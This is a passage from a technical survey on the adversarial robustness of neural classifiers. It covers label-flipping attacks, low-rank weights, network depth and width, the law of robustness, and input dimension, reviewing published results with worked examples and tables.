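Recomputing the distances matters because changing the input to flip one label can also bring another label closer to flipping. Suppose the goal is to flip two labels. Labels A and B have the same weight vector $(1, 0)$, with scores of 1 and 1.2, and label C has the weight vector $(0, 1)$ and a score of 1.1. The search starts with A, which takes a change of 1. This lowers B's score to 0.2, so the search picks B next, and a total change of 1.2 flips both. A method that ranks the labels only once, at the original input, would choose A and C, which takes a change of about 1.49.

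A more thorough greedy search would run a separate attack for every candidate label before each choice. By the paper's count, reaching a set of 5 out of 16 labels would take 74 attacks, compared with 4 for GASE. In the experiments, GASE flipped about as many labels as the thorough search, and sometimes more. Both flipped clearly more than choosing labels at random, ranking them once at the start, or following the gradient of the total loss, especially at small budgets. Following that gradient works poorly because it can push labels that are already wrong further from the correct answer.

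Yang and colleagues also prove that randomised greedy search reaches at least a quarter of the best possible value, where the value is the number of flipped labels minus the squared length of the change to the input. That value depends on the units, because measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies the squared length by about 65,000. The proof also replaces each score with a linear approximation, so for a real network the search, like any other attack, gives only a lower bound on how many labels an attacker can flip.

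### Experiments with nuclear-norm penalties

The experiments cover four datasets. Linear support vector machines classify the Creepware apps and Genbase, a set of 662 proteins with 27 labels. Inception-V3, a deep image network, classifies VOC2012 (17,125 photographs, 20 labels) and Planet (40,479 satellite images, 17 labels). Yang and colleagues encouraged low rank by penalising the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. In the deep networks, they applied this penalty only to the last layer.

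On all four datasets, attacks flipped fewer labels when the penalty was stronger. The penalty helped more than adversarial training, and combining the two worked best. The trend was similar for a second image network, ResNet50, and for the Creepware classifiers under a different attack.

The strongest penalties also made the classifiers much less accurate on unattacked data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the classifier finds. The micro score pools all decisions, and the macro score gives rare and common labels equal weight.

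| Dataset | No penalty: micro / macro | Penalty 0.01: micro / macro | Penalty 0.1: micro / macro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | 0.760 / 0.662 | 0.600 / 0.343 | 0.471 / 0.110 |
| Genbase | 0.991 / 0.733 | 0.929 / 0.546 | 0.634 / 0.209 |
| VOC2012 | 0.827 / 0.736 | 0.819 / 0.709 | 0.602 / 0.143 |
| Planet | 0.822 / 0.361 | 0.819 / 0.347 | 0.695 / 0.192 |

A classifier's predictions can be hard to flip because they barely depend on its input. Creepware apps have an average of 2.07 labels each, so a classifier that always predicts none of the 16 labels makes only 2.07 errors per app on average, whatever the attacker does. The most heavily penalised classifier's macro score of 0.110 suggests that it rarely predicted the less common labels. The results at a penalty of 0.01 on the two image datasets are better evidence, because the networks there lost little accuracy.

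Even there, the experiment doesn't isolate rank, because a nuclear-norm penalty shrinks the large singular values as well as the small ones. In the simplest case, we look for the matrix $X$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|X - A\|_F^2 + \lambda\|X\|_{\mathrm{nuc}}.$$

The solution subtracts $\lambda$ from every singular value of $A$ and replaces any negative result with zero. The earlier example matrix had singular values of 6.71 and 2.24. With $\lambda = 2.24$, they become 4.47 and 0. The rank falls from 2 to 1, but the spectral norm also falls by a third. Setting only the smaller singular value to zero would have left the spectral norm at 6.71.

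An older result has the same ambiguity. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Langenberg, Balda and colleagues, 2019) found that combining nuclear-norm and sparsity penalties made networks significantly more robust, though less so than adversarial training. It also found that adversarial training tends to produce low-rank, sparse weights.

### Changing the rank directly

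Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, tested these claims by raising or lowering the rank of trained networks. To lower it, they repeatedly replaced the weight matrices with low-rank approximations and retrained. To raise it, they clipped the singular values during fine-tuning. They measured the result by the effective rank, the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm. A matrix with $k$ equal non-zero singular values has an effective rank of $\sqrt k$, and rescaling the matrix doesn't change its effective rank.

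For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a 20-step maximum-norm attack left these accuracies:

| Training | Budget | Unchanged rank | Lower rank | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 31.98% | 31.53% | 22.01% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 35.38% | 33.68% | 35.55% |

Lowering the rank never helped. The paper concludes that rank has little or no effect in practice, which fits the results for adversarially trained networks well. With ordinary training, however, raising the rank reduced performance by ten percentage points, and by about as much in a version of the network without skip connections. Clipping changes the whole spectrum of singular values, so rank may not be the cause of that loss.

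### Networks trained at low rank

Engineers often use low-rank matrices to save memory. They write a weight matrix as $USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have only $k$ columns and $S$ is a small $k \times k$ matrix, and train the three factors instead of the full matrix. In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023), Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues found that low-rank training tends to make networks easier to attack. They attribute this to a few singular values growing very large to make up for the missing parameters.

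The condition number of a weight matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest non-zero one. In a small network trained on MNIST, the condition numbers of the low-rank layers rose far more during training than those of the full-rank layers. Training low-rank networks while forcing the singular values of each layer to stay close together restored much of the lost robustness, and sometimes more than was lost.

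Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the hard limit with a penalty on the spread of the squared singular values. Their method also adjusts the rank of each layer during training. Both groups used one-step attacks, which gave the following accuracies:

| Test | Full rank | Ordinary low-rank training | Low rank with similar singular values |
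|---|---|---|---|
| Savostianova and colleagues: VGG16 on CIFAR-10, 50% of parameters removed | 46.4% | 32.3–38.6% | 52.1% |
| The same, 80% removed | 46.4% | 28.8–32.3% | 42.4% |
| Schotthöfer and colleagues: VGG16 on UCM, about 95% removed | 55.0% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| The same for a vision transformer, about 87% removed | 89.7% | 62.5% | 69.9% |

The networks from Schotthöfer and colleagues had nearly the same accuracy without an attack, so poor training alone does not explain their lower robustness.

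But the condition number can't be the whole explanation. Savostianova and colleagues also trained full-rank networks whose layers all had a condition number of exactly 1, and the best of these reached 45.1% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the ordinary network. Their low-rank networks with half the parameters reached 41.6% when the condition number was exactly 1 and 52.1% when it was allowed to be as high as 1.1.

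There is also a problem in the theory. Both papers use an inequality that limits a network's relative sensitivity by the product of its layers' condition numbers. Relative sensitivity compares the percentage change in the output with the percentage change in the input. The inequality can fail for low-rank matrices because they discard part of their input. The matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

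has a condition number of 1, since it has only one non-zero singular value. It turns the input $(0.01, 1)$ into $(0.01, 0)$. Adding $(0.01, 0)$ to the input changes its length by very little and amounts to a perturbation of about 1%, but it doubles the output. The relative change therefore grows by a factor of about 100.

The spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, may explain part of the damage instead. In one VGG16 layer that Schotthöfer and colleagues examined, the condition number rose from 1.97 at full rank to 3.38 at low rank. Most of this increase came from the largest singular value, which rose from 1.86 to 2.78, while the smallest fell only from 0.94 to 0.82. Keeping the singular values close together also prevents the largest from being much larger than the others, so the remedy is consistent with both explanations.

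Low rank did help in some tests. Under an attack called Mixup at its highest strength, the VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 kept 16.1% accuracy at full rank, 39.0% after ordinary low-rank training and 81.3% with the penalty. In another test, the attacker altered images to fool the full-rank network, then gave the same images to the low-rank one. At the highest budget, the full-rank network classified 33.2% correctly and the low-rank network 76.0%. This protects against an attacker who doesn't know about the compression, but one who attacks the low-rank network directly can find other changes.

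### Separating rank from scale

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, held the Frobenius norm fixed while they lowered the rank. Under this condition, low rank forces the spectral norm up. The squared singular values have to add up to $\|W\|_F^2$, so if only $k$ of them are non-zero,

$$\|W\|_2 \ge \frac{\|W\|_F}{\sqrt k}.$$

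For example, a $400 \times 400$ matrix with a Frobenius norm of 20 has a spectral norm of 1 if all 400 singular values are 1. A rank-4 matrix with the same Frobenius norm has a spectral norm of at least 10.

Barsbey and colleagues build their theory on an upper bound for matrices that are only approximately low-rank. Suppose the $q$ largest singular values of an $h \times h$ matrix make up a share $1 - e$ of the nuclear norm, and the $q$-th is a fraction $\beta$ smaller than the largest. Then

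$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-e}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{q}\,\|W\|_F.$$

In the example with four equal singular values, this upper bound is 100, while the true value is 10. An increase in the upper bound doesn't by itself show that the spectral norm has increased, but the lower bound above does.

To test the idea, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They applied a nuclear-norm penalty and rescaled the first weight matrix to the same Frobenius norm after every training step. This separated the two effects that were combined in Yang and colleagues' experiments. As the penalty grew, the matrix came closer to low rank and accuracy under attack fell sharply.

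Measurements inside the network supported the proposed cause. The attacks lined up more closely with the directions that the matrix stretches most, and the change in the hidden layer grew relative to the layer's original output, which a change of scale alone would not explain. Another experiment varied the rank in networks with two hidden layers. The paper's bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured increase in loss under attack.

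Low-rank training had the same effect on a fully connected network for CIFAR-10 with a fixed Frobenius norm. It also made a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed norm less robust. The researchers report that the pattern persists under adversarial training.

A penalty can lower a weight matrix's rank and its overall scale together. The lower rank concentrates the network's sensitivity in a few directions, while the smaller scale reduces it in all of them. Barsbey and colleagues observed both effects with a related penalty that encourages whole rows of weights to become zero, and the harm from concentration eventually outweighed the benefit of smaller scale. The same trade-off could explain why nuclear-norm penalties improved robustness for Yang and colleagues and for Langenberg and colleagues, since neither group reports holding the scale fixed.

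How a network gets its low rank also matters. *Decomposed Trust* looks at language models whose weight matrices have been replaced by low-rank factors.

Factorised models lost less accuracy under attack than the originals. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) attributes this to the removal of small singular values, which lowers the condition number. Training at low rank from the start raised the condition number in the image networks, because the largest singular values grew. But removing the small singular values of a trained matrix doesn't change its spectral norm, so the product bound stays the same and can't explain the improvement.

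## Do deeper or wider networks flip more easily?

The product bound contains one spectral norm per layer, so adding layers can raise or lower it. Ten ReLU layers with a norm of 1.2 each can lengthen an input change by a factor of up to 6.2, while ten with a norm of 0.9 each shrink it to at most 0.35 of its length. Width affects the product bound only through the norms, but it is a separate factor in several bounds for unseen inputs.

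A network can also grow without classifying any input differently. In a network with one hidden layer, we can replace each hidden unit with two copies of itself and halve the weights from the copies to the output, and the scores stay the same for every input. The first spectral norm grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and the second shrinks by the same factor, so the product bound doesn't change either. A bound that multiplies the norms by the width would double. Similarly, an extra layer that only passes on the previous layer's non-negative outputs has a norm of 1, so it changes neither the scores nor the product bound.

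Size therefore matters only through the functions that a network can compute and the ones that training finds.

### Depth and the scale of the initial weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied how sensitivity depends on the random weights from which training starts. Their measure, which they call perturbation stability, is

$$\mathcal P(f,\varepsilon) = \mathbb E\,\big\|\nabla f(x)^\top(\hat x - x)\big\|_2,$$

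where $\hat x$ is a random point within a 2-norm distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The average also runs over the inputs and the random initial weights. Despite the name, a larger value means a less stable network.

The measure describes the effect of random noise, not of an attack. To first order, in a network with 784 inputs and a single score, random noise changes the score on average by about 1/35 as much as the best attack of the same size. This ratio is the same for every gradient, so the measure still ranks such networks by their average gradient length.

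The main theorem covers lazy training, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values. For a ReLU network with $L$ layers, width $m$, $d$ inputs and $K$ outputs, it gives these bounds, without constants:

| Initialisation | Variance of the hidden weights | Bound on $\mathcal P(f,\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| He | $2/m$ | $\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{K/d}$ |
| LeCun | $1/m$ | The same expression times $2^{-(L-2)/2}$ |

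Under He initialisation, depth makes the bound worse. With 784 inputs, 10 outputs and a width of 1,000, going from 5 layers to 10 raises the bound from 0.12 to about 13. At a width of 10,000, the bound stays near 0.12, which agrees with Dirksen and colleagues' finding that depth hardly affects the Lipschitz constant of wide random networks. Under LeCun initialisation, the extra factor is 1/16 for ten layers, and depth eventually lowers the bound exponentially.

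At the start of training, however, the two initialisations differ only in scale. Every LeCun weight is a He weight divided by $\sqrt2$, and these networks have no added constants, so the LeCun network's scores are the He network's scores divided by $2^{L/2}$. The same attacks flip both networks, as with a rescaled linear classifier, although the measure has a different value for each.

Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and found that the sensitivity measure rose with depth under He initialisation and fell under LeCun initialisation. The initial scale therefore still affects sensitivity after training, but we can't tell which networks were easier to flip without knowing their margins.

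The theory predicts that the measure rises and then falls as width increases. The first term in the bound is largest at $m = L^3/2$, which is 500 for ten layers, and then shrinks towards zero. In networks trained on MNIST with widths from 16 to 16,384, the measure rose and then fell at all five depths. The formula predicts this shape correctly but not the position of the peak. For two layers, it puts the peak at a width of 4, below the narrowest network tested.

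A second theorem covers two-layer networks whose weights start much smaller and change a lot during training. For these networks, the bound falls steadily as width increases, and so did the measured values. But the theorem applies only early in training, when the networks' scores may still be very small.

### The law of robustness

A network can be both accurate and smooth only if it has enough parameters to represent such a function. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant of any function that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions with $p$ parameters:

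$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithms. "Fits" here means that the training error is clearly below the noise level, the part of the squared error that no function of the input can remove on new data. For 60,000 examples with 784 inputs, a model with 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28, and reducing it to about 1 would take 47 million parameters.

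The argument is easiest to follow with random labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and inputs of length about 1:

1. On many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function is nearly constant. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, the probability that $f(x)$ lies further than $t$ from its mean is at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2c\Lambda^2)}$ for some constant $c$. This property is called isoperimetry.
2. To fit the labels, $f$ has to be near 1 on about half of the examples and near $-1$ on the rest. Its mean can't be close to both values, so a fit on all $n$ examples has a probability of order $e^{-nd/\Lambda^2}$, leaving out constants in the exponent.
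3. If the class contains $N$ functions, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most $N$ times as large. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless $\ln N$ is at least of order $nd/\Lambda^2$.
4. With $p$ parameters of limited size, a covering argument replaces the class with a finite list whose $\ln N$ is about $p$, up to logarithms. Solving for $\Lambda$ gives the law.

The law needs the noise assumption because without noise a small, smooth function might fit the data perfectly. The law also doesn't apply to a network whose training stops once its error reaches the noise level. Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian inputs and for points spread evenly over a sphere, among others. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) obtains the same rate under weaker conditions and for inputs that depend on one another. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) makes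 no such assumption, but its bound loses the factor $d$. That bound is of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, which is weak once there are more parameters than examples.

The law can't be improved much for function classes in general. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump of the right height at each training example. This takes $n(d+1)$ parameters and gives a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with $n$ or $d$.

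Peter's version states the law's constants explicitly but does not try to optimise them. For random labels, a perfect fit, 60,000 examples, 784 inputs and 60,000 parameters, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.03, even with the most favourable values for the other quantities. Any function that is 1 at one point of the unit sphere and $-1$ at another already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. The law is therefore useful for showing how the quantities scale, but the number it gives for a particular network is not.

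For a network with $L$ layers and weights of limited size, the bound becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Lp)}$. Taken literally, this favours using parameters for depth instead of width. But if the product of the layers' spectral norms (counting norms below 1 as 1) is at most $P$, then $\ln P$ can replace $L$, and the bound barely depends on depth. Bubeck and Sellke know of no example in which depth gives the advantage that the first formula allows.

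For two layers, $p$ is roughly $md$, so the law gives $\sqrt{n/m}$, and a smooth fit needs about one hidden unit per training example. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, without limiting the weights. The proof counts the distinct hyperplanes where the function has a kink. The duplicated hidden units in the earlier example share their kinks, so they don't weaken the bound. Conversely, Shmalo constructs a ReLU network with $2n$ hidden units and a bounded Lipschitz constant for well-separated data in high dimensions.

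### What changes when the weights are bounded

Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, replace the parameter count with limits on the weights. For two layers with $m$ hidden units they again obtain $\sqrt{n/m}$, divided by the weight limits. For $L$ layers, they limit the 1-norm of the weights entering each unit to $B$. Any network in this class that fits $n$ randomly labelled points then satisfies

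$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; \frac{c\,\sqrt n}{(2B)^L}, \qquad c \approx 0.007.$$

The bound falls exponentially with depth and does not include the width or the number of parameters. Husain and Balle conclude that the number of layers needed for a smooth fit grows at least like $\ln n$. Under the parameter-counting law, by contrast, a smooth fit needs about $nd$ parameters, which can be in wide layers or in many layers.

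Part of the exponential effect may come from the proof. The bound is a constant divided by an upper bound on the class's Rademacher complexity, so a loose complexity bound weakens the result. The factor $2^L$ comes from a layer-by-layer argument that Golowich and colleagues sharpened for ReLU networks.

The weight limits also cap the Lipschitz constant of any network in the class at $B^L$. If $B = 1$, the constant is at most 1 at any depth. The law then restricts which datasets the network can fit, and extra layers matter because they make a fit possible. If $B = 2$, ten layers allow a constant of up to 1,024, so deeper networks may also be much less smooth. With 60,000 examples, $c\sqrt n$ is only 1.7, so for $B = 1$ the lower bound is already below 1 with a single layer.

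### Why a large network can still be easy to flip

A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant means that small networks cannot fit noisy data smoothly. It does not limit how large the constant can be for large networks, whose extra parameters may not make them smoother. Peter cites a result by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on random-feature models, which keep their first layer random and train only the last. In the setting they analysed, these models stay non-robust however large they become, while another type of model becomes robust once $p$ reaches about $nd$.

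Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with published tests on MNIST but stressed that the comparison was highly speculative. In those tests, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the images effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions, the law predicts that a smooth fit needs between 1 and 10 million parameters. The rough agreement is encouraging, but the tests measured accuracy on new images after adversarial training, while the law concerns the fit to training data.

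These can come apart completely. *Does Order Matter* proves that a function with squared training error $\widehat R_0$ and Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ has a robust generalisation gap of at least

$$\sigma^2 - \Big(\sqrt{\widehat R_0} + \Lambda\varepsilon\Big)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise level. With random labels of $\pm1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$. If a network fits them perfectly with a Lipschitz constant of 1, a budget of 0.1 raises its training error to at most 0.01, but its adversarial risk on new inputs is at least 1. A network large enough for a smooth fit can thus withstand attacks on all its training examples and still be useless on new ones.

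The Lipschitz constant of the scores is informative only relative to the margins, so *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a finite class of $N$ classifiers with $p = \ln N \ge n$, it shows that, under some regularity conditions, a classifier whose training error is clearly below the lowest true error in the class has an average distance of at most order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ in high dimensions. To keep this distance from shrinking as $d$ grows, $p$ must again be of order $nd$. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimated average distance and test accuracy both increased with network width.

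### Depth and width in trained networks

In an early test of depth, Fawzi and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, stopping training early where necessary so that all three had an error of about 35%. They then measured the average change needed to flip an image's classification, relative to the image's length. A second layer raised this distance substantially, and a third added little. Changing the width (the number of feature maps) of a one-layer network had barely any effect. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, VGG-16 and VGG-19 both had a relative distance of about 0.003.

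Depth may have the opposite effect on other data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) compared attack success rates at five depths for networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic. It argues that deeper networks have more convoluted decision boundaries, which give gradient-based attacks more to exploit.

For width, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, separated accuracy from stability under attack. An input counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and the attack doesn't change the answer. They trained 34-layer WideResNets, a family of image networks with an adjustable width factor, on CIFAR-10. Their training method, TRADES, adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for outputs that change under attack, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The attack took 20 steps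 within a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The last column follows from the two accuracies:

| Width factor | $\lambda$ | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Answers unchanged by the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 47.8% | 69.3% | 37.3% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 54.5% | 68.3% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 54.2% | 67.3% | 36.2% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 48.0% | 71.9% | 34.9% |
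| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 55.6% | 72.0% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 56.4% | 72.0% | 31.4% |

With the same $\lambda$, wider networks were more accurate but kept fewer of their answers under attack. Wu and colleagues conclude that width harms stability and that wider networks need a larger $\lambda$. With the best $\lambda$ for each width, the share of unchanged answers was about 72% in all three networks, and the wider ones were more accurate under attack because they were more accurate before it.

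The share of unchanged answers is an imperfect measure of how easily a network flips, though, because it includes inputs the network already gets wrong. An attack designed to make the correct class less likely isn't aimed at changing wrong answers. With $\lambda = 6$, roughly nine in ten wrong answers stayed the same, compared with fewer than two in three correct ones. A more accurate network has fewer wrong answers, so its share of unchanged answers can fall even if its correct answers are no easier to flip. By attack success rate, the widest network did slightly better than the narrowest at $\lambda = 6$.

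Width did make correct answers easier to flip under standard adversarial training ($\lambda = 1$ in the paper's notation). The success rate rose from 37.9% at width factor 1 to 41.5% at width factor 10. The measured local Lipschitz constants were also generally larger in wider networks.

The paper's theoretical explanation is weaker than these measurements because it gives only an upper bound, of order $\sqrt{mL}$, on the input gradient of networks close to their initial weights. Zhu and colleagues later derived a bound for their average measure that levels off as the width increases.

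Architecture can matter much less than the training method. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compared ResNet-50 with WideResNet-70-16, a much deeper and wider network, on CIFAR-10. Decision boundaries differed far less between the two architectures than between ordinary and adversarial training. *NERO-Net* (2026) points out that most studies of architecture test only adversarially trained networks, which makes it hard to isolate the architecture's effect. One such study that it cites found that reducing the width and depth of a network's last stage can improve robustness, so it also matters where in a network units are added.

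### How robustness scales with model size

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They fitted the loss, which combines ordinary and adversarial performance, with the formula

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

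where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the images. A larger network reduces only the first term, so the benefit of size runs out unless the data grow too. With good synthetic images, the best use of ten times as much computation was about 3.6 times as many parameters and 2.7 times as many images.

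Following this rule, they trained a network that reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, three percentage points above the previous record. A network a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher. The older network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found the same dependence in the certified accuracy of networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. More training data helped, but the gains eventually diminished if the network stayed the same size.

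A 2025 study reports a simple relation between size and attack success across many image models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits the success rate, in percent, by

$$141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{number of parameters}),$$

so a network with ten times as many parameters has a success rate about 13 points lower. However, the average covers random perturbations, masks placed over the image, and datasets of corrupted or redrawn images. None of these searches for the worst change to each input, so the formula can't predict success against an attacker who does.

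*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes that many attacks succeed more often with more computation, so comparing model sizes at one fixed attack strength gives limited evidence of how size affects robustness.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much computation goes into training. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, compared with somewhat more than $10^{21}$ for their best network. In a small test, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images according to their original labels, because some of the changes had made the image look like a different class. Under the usual definition of adversarial risk, an answer that fits what such an altered image now shows still counts as wrong, and making a network deeper or wider cannot remove that part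 of the error.

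## How much does the number of input dimensions matter?

A larger image gives an attacker more pixels to change, but whether this makes the classifier's output easier to flip depends on the norm used to measure the attacker's budget. Suppose inputs have 10,000 coordinates, each with mean 0.02 in class A and $-0.02$ in class B, plus independent noise of standard deviation 1. A linear classifier adds up the coordinates and outputs A if the sum is positive. For class A the sum has mean 200 and standard deviation 100, so the error rate without an attack is $\Phi(-2) \approx 2.3\%$, as in the earlier 100-dimensional example.

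With a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, an attacker can lower the sum by 1,000, to a mean of $-800$, which flips almost every answer. With a 2-norm budget of 1, the attacker can lower it by only 100, and the error rises to 15.9%. The first attack is much stronger because changing 10,000 coordinates by 0.1 each makes a change with a 2-norm of 10.

The table compares the two examples. It gives the smallest change that brings an input with its class's average score to the decision boundary.

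| Norm of the budget | 100 dimensions, means $\pm 0.2$ | 10,000 dimensions, means $\pm 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2-norm | 2 | 2 |
| 1-norm | 20 | 200 |

The ordinary error is the same in both columns. With 100 times as many dimensions, the perturbation needed to flip the classifier is ten times smaller in the maximum norm, the same size in the 2-norm and ten times larger in the 1-norm. The 2-norm of the inputs also grows from about 10 to about 100, so a limit on the perturbation set as a fixed percentage of that norm would make the attack easier in the larger problem.

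No classifier could have an error below 50% against a maximum-norm budget of 0.1 here, because the budget exceeds the class means of $\pm 0.02$.

### Gradients at the start of training

Untrained networks follow the same pattern, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved. Consider a single unit with $d$ inputs. Its starting weights usually have a variance of order $1/d$, which keeps its output at the same scale whatever the number of inputs, so a typical weight has size $1/\sqrt d$. A maximum-norm attacker can make all $d$ changes push the same way and move the output by about

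$$\varepsilon \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

The classifier's output doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions $d$, so the attack becomes stronger relative to the output. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted that the attack's effect would grow in proportion to $d$, because they ignored how the weights shrink as $d$ increases.

The same holds for deep ReLU networks. A score's gradient is the sum of the contributions from every path between an input and the output. More layers or units create more paths, but the usual starting weights shrink each path's contribution just enough to compensate. The gradient's 2-norm therefore doesn't depend on $d$ or on the architecture, and its 1-norm grows like $\sqrt d$. The proof assumes that ReLU switches off half the units independently of the weights, which is approximately true at the start of training. It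 covers convolutional networks but not residual ones, which add a layer's input to its output.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability grows like $\sqrt d$ in every norm. For norms other than the maximum norm, this depends on their choice to let the $p$-norm budget grow like $d^{1/p}$, which matches a fixed change per pixel. In the 2-norm, the whole factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from this growth in the budget. With a fixed 2-norm budget, dimension has no effect on the first-order change in the scores.

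To test whether the effect of input dimension persists after training changes the weights, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. After ordinary training, the 1-norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and small maximum-norm attacks changed more answers on larger images, while accuracy without an attack stayed the same.

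This experiment is good evidence that the vulnerability came from the networks. A network could average each block of copied pixels and classify the resulting small image. An attacker who can change every copy by $\varepsilon$ can change the average by at most $\varepsilon$, so such a network would be exactly as robust as one trained on the small images. Ordinary training didn't produce such a network, but strong enough adversarial training removed nearly all the effect of dimension, and accuracy fell little up to that point.

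Higher resolution can even help. On about 80,000 larger photographs in 12 classes, adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at full resolution, where the extra pixels carried real information, than on shrunken versions.

Adversarial training didn't fully solve the problem on new images. Gradients were larger on test images than on training images, and the difference grew during training and with $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks may stay about as sensitive away from the training data as they were at initialization.

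### Random networks flip after a short step

Gradient length alone doesn't prove that an answer will flip, because the gradient may change along the way. For networks with random weights, several proofs rule this out. The simplest case, from Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, has one hidden layer of $k$ units:

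$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^k a_i\,\psi(w_i \cdot x).$$

Here $\psi$ is the activation, each $a_i$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and each $w_i$ has Gaussian entries with variance $1/d$. The input has length $\sqrt d$, so its entries have typical size 1. With high probability:

1. The output has size about 1. The sum has $k$ terms of size about 1 with random signs, so it is about $\sqrt k$, and the factor in front cancels this.
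2. The gradient has length about 1.
3. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt d$. For smooth activations, a step of length 1 changes it by only about $1/\sqrt d$, apart from constants and logarithms.

The network is therefore almost linear near $x$, and a single step of length about 1 against the gradient flips a positive output. Relative to the input, this step has length

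$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt d},$$

or 1% for 10,000 inputs and 0.26% for a colour photograph of $224 \times 224$ pixels. For ReLU networks, one fixed line of attack works for most inputs: the attacker can move along $\sum_i a_i w_i$, which doesn't depend on $x$.

ReLU has no useful second derivative, so the third step needs a different proof. A small input change alters the gradient only by switching units on or off, and few units are close enough to zero to switch. With 10,000 inputs, a step of length 1 in a fixed direction switches about 0.3% of the units. The attacker may choose the direction after seeing the weights, so the proof has to bound the fraction of units that switch for all directions at once.

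Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, had already proved a similar result for networks whose layers shrink rapidly. They follow the gradient in many small steps, so they only need it to stay long, even if its direction changes. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, then extended the one-step result to any fixed depth. The proofs have these conditions:

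| Result | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed depth, ReLU | Every layer much narrower than the one before |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth activation | Less than exponential in $d$ |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | Above order $d\ln^2 d$ and below about $e^{d^{0.24}}$ |
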